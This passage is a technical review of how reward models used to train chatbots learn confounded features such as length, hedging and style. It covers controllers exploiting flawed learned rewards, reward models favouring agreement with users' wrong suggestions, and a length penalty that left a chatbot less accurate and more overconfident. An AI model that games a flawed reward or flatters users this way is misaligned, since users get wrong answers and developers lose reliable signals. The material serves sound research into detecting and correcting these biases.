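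Pretrained knowledge is a better candidate because it contains information about what people want, and there is good evidence that it affects how a model generalizes. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) trained eleven language models on new relations derived from ones they already knew. The models generalized better when a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the hidden state, could recover the original answers before training. Their mistakes also reflected this earlier structure. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the errors.

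*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that heavy reliance on pretraining works best when the new task uses exactly the features that pretraining used, and light reliance works best when it uses none of them. A developer who doesn't know which of two confounded features the raters care about can't tell which case applies.

More capable models don't reliably avoid the accidental feature either. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied Tülu 3, a family of open chatbots with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same example answers. All three models had learned accidental patterns, such as giving short replies in Malay and Indonesian, though the smallest followed them most consistently. This result bears on the objection only indirectly, because the models aren't reward models and the accidental patterns may not have been perfectly confounded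 with anything.

A strong pretrained model may still favor the right feature most of the time, which wouldn't be surprising for correctness over length. But that preference comes from the model's prior, and a model that favors the wrong feature fits the comparisons equally well.

### Identical preference data on different backbones

If the pretrained model settles what the comparisons leave undetermined, reward models built on different pretrained models should differ on those points even when trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five copies of T5, an older language model, with different random seeds, then training each copy five times on the same preferences. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on new pairs from the same source, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on both preference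 tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Some of those choices must have been between nearly equal answers, since the models ranked only about 65 to 71% of ordinary pairs correctly. But models with the same pretraining seed picked the same answer more often, so the pretrained model accounts for part of the difference.

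*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had already sorted many of the words into agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Before any reward training, the underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

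The ten models came from several developers who used different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with identical pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 or so of 9,578 steps, then levelled off without closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs.

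Qwen, a model from Alibaba, was an exception. A Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during training, may have widened, and was still there after the largest run.

If the words differed only along unidentified directions, so that the comparisons contained no information about them, plain gradient descent on a fixed backbone would have left the gap unchanged. The Llama and Gemma models moved toward each other, which is hard to explain unless the data pushed both the same way. AdamW and a trainable backbone can change scores without evidence, but there is no obvious reason for them to bring two different models together.

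Slow learning explains the narrowing and could also explain the levelling off. In the earlier example with 1% unusual pairs, the typical gap settles almost immediately, but the split keeps drifting long afterwards, too slowly to notice on a short plot. The Llama model's full ranking of words was also still changing after the averages had settled, with about one in eight pairs of words in a different order at step 4,000 than at the end. But slow progress toward a shared answer doesn't explain Qwen, whose gap did not shrink.

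The effect of dataset size is also ambiguous because runs with more data also had more training updates, and either could have reduced the gap. Every run made two passes through its data, so the run with 106,000 pairs had about 13,000 updates and the run with 13,000 pairs had about 1,600. Other reward models, which Christian and colleagues did not train, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term designed to preserve the backbone's language ability.

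Most likely, ordinary preference data contain a little evidence about agency and communion, and the backbone supplies the rest. Two more training runs would help separate the causes. Training on the 13,000 pairs for 13,000 updates would show how much of the improvement came from longer training, although repeating the same pairs might cause overfitting. Adding a few hundred pairs that compare an agency answer directly with a communion answer would show whether the models converge once the data contain the missing comparison.

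## Experiments on confounded features and attempts to separate them

The calculations so far predict that a reward model can rank almost every training pair correctly and still rely on the wrong feature. Researchers have found such reward models, first for simulated robots and then for language models, and have tried many remedies. Some add comparisons in which one confounded feature differs without the other, while others keep the same comparisons and add a rule for choosing among weights that fit equally well.

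### Accurate reward models and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The training data were 52,326 pairs of recorded attempts, made by a skilled controller with varying amounts of random noise. They used a known true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, then used it to train a new controller by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second controller on the true reward.

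| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing controller a higher score than the successful one (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task), so weak reinforcement learning can't explain the failures.

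In most recordings of the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance from the mouth and its signed position along the line of approach decreased together. The two diverge only behind the head, where the signed position keeps falling while the distance grows. The reward model had learned to favour a lower signed position, so the new controller moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

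In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. The controller trained on this reward model folded the arm and spun it. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the controller's behaviour, and the more of them Tien and colleagues left in, the worse it performed. Test accuracy also rose slightly without these inputs, so the recordings contained some evidence against them, and the confounding was strong but not perfect. Tien and colleagues also found that some reward models with over 99% test accuracy still produced bad controllers.

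### Truthfulness and instruction-following

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar directly varied the strength of the confounding. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers with separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. To label pairs, they set the true reward to a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They trained reward models on only the text and the labels, using training sets that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on reversed pairs, in which the correlation was negative.

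| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would see a drop of less than two points, but the drop on reversed pairs is nearly seven. This can happen if a model puts a weight of 0.5 on each score when the true weights are 0.75 for instructions and 0.25 for truthfulness. If one answer leads by a point on both scores, both sets of weights give it a lead of 1. If it leads by a point on instructions and trails by a point on truthfulness, its true lead is 0.5, but the model scores the two answers equally, so its choice is no better than chance.

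Confounding accounts for about half of the gap between the columns at a training correlation of 0.9. The gap there is 9.8 points, but it is already 4.8 points with no correlation, probably because the two scores partly cancel in the reversed pairs and make the comparisons closer.

In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the labeling objective matched the type of prompt, up to perfect confounding. They used HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset in two halves with different types of prompts. Raters judged every pair in one half for helpfulness and every pair in the other for harmlessness. A reward model that receives the objective as an input could therefore fit the original data by changing its standard according to either the objective or the prompt type. The experiment used a version with added synthetic labels, so that each half also had judgments by the other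 standard.

One experiment compared three reward model designs. The first added the objective to the input. The second computed shared features and gave each objective its own score head. The third also penalized the shared features if another network could use them to predict the objective. When objective and prompt type always matched in training, as in the original dataset, all three scored just below 55% on mismatched cases. Adding a few mismatched pairs to the training data helped all three, and the second design then did better than the first, and the third better still.

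### The objection that perfect confounding is rare

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call perfect correlation unrealistic and describe the falling accuracy in their first experiment as a statistical problem that enough data would solve. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63. *Preference learning in shades of gray* finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have only a limited influence on which answer raters chose. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human votes in Chatbot Arena.

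The objection is largely right for length. If the correct answer were shorter in 43% of pairs, fewer than 300 pairs would be enough to separate the two features in the earlier two-feature example. A length bias in a model trained on tens of thousands of ordinary pairs therefore needs another explanation. Raters may prefer longer answers, or training may have stopped too early.

The objection is weaker for features that nobody thinks to check. HH-RLHF is a widely used dataset, and its collection process completely confounded objective with prompt type. Some combinations of a hidden state's thousands of features will also hardly vary in any dataset. A combination that is rare in the training data may not stay rare. The spoon was seldom behind the head in the recordings, but reinforcement learning moved it there because the learned reward was higher there.

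### Biases in leading reward models

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested for length bias included the leader on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench. All five also had other biases. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the one without the hedge, although hedging is better in that case.

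To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model already ranked correctly, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured agreeing with the user in 24 to 63% of cases. The models' scores also varied with the order of answer options and with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations with writing style averaged about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

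The RM-Bench benchmark comes closer to the unusual pair in the opening example. It measures accuracy both when the better answer has the more attractive style and when the worse answer does. Lamparth and colleagues report that its top-ranked model scored 89.0% in the first case and 46.6%, below chance, in the second.

Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty. A reward model that penalizes hedging may therefore have learned the raters' preferences correctly. If so, training on more varied pairs would not remove the penalty, as it would if the penalty came from a confounded feature.

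### Recombined and edited pairs

One way to create new combinations of features is to pair prompts with answers to other prompts. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) take three prompts with two answers each and keep one of the prompts. Each of its own answers counts as better than each of the four answers borrowed from the other two prompts, which gives eight new pairs. Any two borrowed answers count as a tie, which gives six more.

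The ties can separate the effects of correctness and length even when the two are perfectly confounded. Suppose the correct answer is always 200 words longer and wins 90% of the time. As before, the data determine only a + 2b = 2.20, where a is the weight on correctness and b is the weight on each hundred words. Two borrowed answers are both wrong for the new prompt, so they don't differ in correctness, but one may still be 200 words longer. The target for a tie is 0.5. With the earlier weight of b = 0.88, the model predicts 0.85 for the longer answer, so the error is −0.35 and b falls. The only weights that fit both kinds of pair are a = 2.20 and b = 0.

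However, the tie comes from a rule, not a rater, and the rule implies that only an answer's fit to its prompt matters. If raters like clear writing whatever the prompt, the ties will also reduce the weight on clarity.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a model that reads both answers together and is more flexible than a Bradley-Terry reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although Lamparth and colleagues note that accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also used the model's preferences to train a chatbot and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the chatbot's answers with those of a reference chatbot. Its win rate, corrected for answer length, was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% without the new pairs.

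Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, edited the answers instead. They selected 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 edited pairs. Some edits changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, while others changed its content but kept its length. A reference reward model then scored the originals and the edits. The researchers marked a pair as length-biased if changing only the length reversed the model's preference in more than half of the tests, which happened for 47% of the pairs.

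Suppose the reference model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A had been shortened without losing content. The new training pair contains B and the shortened A, with B labelled as better. Other new pairs contain an answer and a degraded version of the same length. The first kind of label relies on the reference model's judgment at equal length, and the second on the assumption that the edit made the answer worse.

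Both kinds of pair compare answers of roughly equal length, so length nearly cancels and its weight should hardly change. The new pairs could determine both weights if combined with the original ones, but the researchers fine-tuned only on the new pairs. The table shows accuracy on the first RewardBench and on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter answer preferred |
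|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| Existing model, small added layers trained | 49.7% | 24.8% |
| Existing model, all weights trained | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Base language model, trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The second row matches the prediction from cancellation. With the score head frozen and only small added layers trained, the preference for length did not change. Full training removed it, perhaps because the backbone's features changed or because the lengths matched only approximately. But all four models score close to chance on RewardBench. A score of about 50% in the last column means only that the model ignores length on those pairs. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so this test can't detect overcorrection.

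The chatbots improved more than one would expect from these scores. With the fully retrained reward model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and answers became 45% shorter. The uncorrected win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%. Some of the corrected gain may come from the shorter answers themselves, since the length correction is imperfect. In a test cited by Lamparth and colleagues, one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when it was told to write at different lengths. That effect is too small to explain the whole improvement.

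Pukdee and colleagues warn that answer pairs may not fit the Bradley-Terry form when developers make the better answer by editing the worse one, because the two answers are then no longer independent.

A third approach puts length requirements in the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first found that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow explicit length instructions. They then trained a reward model on an augmented dataset to separate preferences about meaning from requirements about length. In principle, such data can break the confounding, because a short answer can be preferred when the prompt asks for one. However, similar pairs didn't help Mao and colleagues' reward model on RewardBench.

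### Penalties on correlation with length

A penalty needs no new pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a second model to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model then minimizes

L = L_BT + |ρ(r, r̂)|,

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, r is the reward, r̂ is the second model's prediction and ρ is their correlation. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the method raised length-corrected win rates in all seven settings that its developers reported, while preference accuracy changed by less than one point.

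The penalty assumes that good answers are no longer than bad ones on average. When that is false, zero correlation with length requires a negative weight on length. In the running example, suppose half of the answers are correct and the wrong answers' lengths vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 100 words. Correctness and length then have a covariance of 0.5, and length has a variance of 2. For the reward to be uncorrelated with length,

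0.5a + 2b = 0,

so b = −a/4. Fitting the 90% win rate still requires a + 2b = 2.20, which gives a = 4.39 and b = −1.10. A correct answer padded with 400 extra words would lose every point that correctness had earned. The penalty has selected a single solution, but it is the wrong one if raters don't care about length.

Other penalties rest on similar assumptions. Lamparth and colleagues describe a causal regularizer that pushes the reward model to treat groups of answers alike when they differ in an unwanted feature. They point out that treating the groups alike is necessary but not sufficient for the reward to ignore the feature. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the scores without retraining. Using only a batch of answers that the reward model has already scored, it estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it.

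Lamparth and colleagues tested this calibration on five reward models, using each to choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the mean absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, where the choice is made, it rose slightly from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the models, a preference for longer answers became a preference for shorter ones. The correlation across prompts includes prompt offsets, which cancel when answers to the same prompt are compared, so removing it may not remove the bias that affects the choice. On grade-school mathematics, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

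### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues changed the hidden state instead of the score. To find a direction for length, they took the padded and concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems. They subtracted the average hidden state of the concise answers from that of the padded ones and scaled the result to length one, which gives a vector p. They then replaced each hidden state h with

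h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along p. Padding moves the hidden state along p on average, so it no longer changes the average reward.

This also uses new comparisons, though it may look like a penalty. The contrasting answers differ in length, but the question and correctness stay the same. The developer, not raters, decided that the two versions should score equally, as Liu and colleagues did with their ties.

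The correction reduced the length bias in all five models. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In Lamparth and colleagues' test with 64 answers per prompt, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.10 to 0.04. By length-corrected win rate, four of the models chose better answers after the correction, and the fifth chose worse ones, winning 46.2% against its uncorrected version.

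Removing a direction works poorly when that direction also carries useful information. Fein and colleagues tried to make the models favour high stated confidence only for correct answers. With α = 1, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. With α = 0.5, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. The method also failed on sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

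The developer also has to know which bias to look for. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Software can count all of these, but agreement with a user's mistake is much harder to measure.

### A length penalty that made a chatbot overconfident

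A penalty can reduce the feature it targets and still make a chatbot worse in another way, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each reward per 100 tokens, and ran each version four times for 600 steps. They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 trivia questions. For the trivia questions, each chatbot wrote its own answer and stated how likely that answer was to be right.

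| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answer rated more confidently than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4. Neither changed much without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause these changes. The changes at 8 points were statistically significant, although the 95% interval for trivia accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues had also found that chatbots' answers were about 125 characters shorter when they endorsed a user's bad behaviour, so the penalty could have increased sycophancy, but a separate test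 found no significant change.

Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, rose from 24 to 43 points, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points. The evidence that the penalty damaged the chatbot is therefore stronger than the evidence that the chatbot learned to sound confident to earn reward. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the second claim directly, but they expect it to hold because reward models give confident answers higher scores and a length penalty discourages hedging. The experiment also used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts.

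### Substitution and cue competition

Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses a simple model that shows how a penalty on one feature can change another. Suppose the chatbot's answers have normally distributed features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ before reinforcement learning. For a linear reward with weights w and a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal chatbot's features have the same covariance and a mean of

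Σw/β.

Lowering the weight on length by 1 therefore changes the average of feature j by −Σ_{length, j}/β. If longer answers tend to hedge more, length and confidence have a negative covariance, so confidence rises even though its own weight stays the same. It rises because the reward no longer favours the long answers that contained the hedging.

In cue competition, by contrast, the weights change. Lamparth and colleagues cite an example from an image-classification experiment, where suppressing one shortcut during training made the classifier rely more on another. Their own length penalty left the reward model frozen, so its features could not compete for weight. The change came from the chatbot's training and from how features correlated in its answers.

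The resemblance is closer if developers train the chatbot to a fixed KL distance instead of fixing β. Suppose length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. At β = 1, the average of each rises by 1. If developers remove the reward for length and keep β the same, the averages of confidence and quality still rise by 1. If they keep the KL distance the same, each rises by 1.22. The features then share a limited KL distance, as cues share a prediction error. Lamparth and colleagues fixed β but also stopped after 600 steps, so their experiment doesn't match either case exactly.

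### What benchmark scores can't detect

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of test answers, which they call the audit distribution, can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit answers the same and changes only the chatbot that will be trained. The table shows the four cases with β = 1, after removing the reward for length. The covariance in the third case is 0.1 here, but the proof allows any small positive value.

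| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every benchmark score is the same in all four rows because the audit answers are the same. The definition of substitution is broad, since it includes any change in an unwanted feature without a gain in quality. In the third row, the chatbot becomes less confident, which some developers might welcome.

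The theorem shows that benchmarks can fail in this way, but not how often they do. It also requires the audit answers to differ from what the chatbot writes before training. If they come from that chatbot and β is known, a developer can reweight them to estimate the result, though the estimate is unreliable when training leads to answers that the original chatbot rarely wrote. In practice, benchmark scores are somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting choices was 0.75 when picking the best of several answers and 0.61 after PPO.

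They then surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias. As far as the available measures could show, the true reward fell in at least one setting for five of them. The evidence for two of the five came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of these two methods was by Fein and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers. Another 12 reported better chatbots but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the effect on the chatbot's true reward. None of the 30 measured whether the trained chatbot had become more confident.

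In the proposed test, a developer would optimize a chatbot against the original reward model and the corrected one, either by picking the best of several answers or with a short run of reinforcement learning, and then compare the two sets of answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with chatbots from at least two model families. They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward scores, because doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

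They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes, which is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in the other features. The practical difficulty is choosing what to measure. Multiple-choice accuracy alone would have missed the damage from the length penalty, and the test can rule out substitution only for features on the developer's list.
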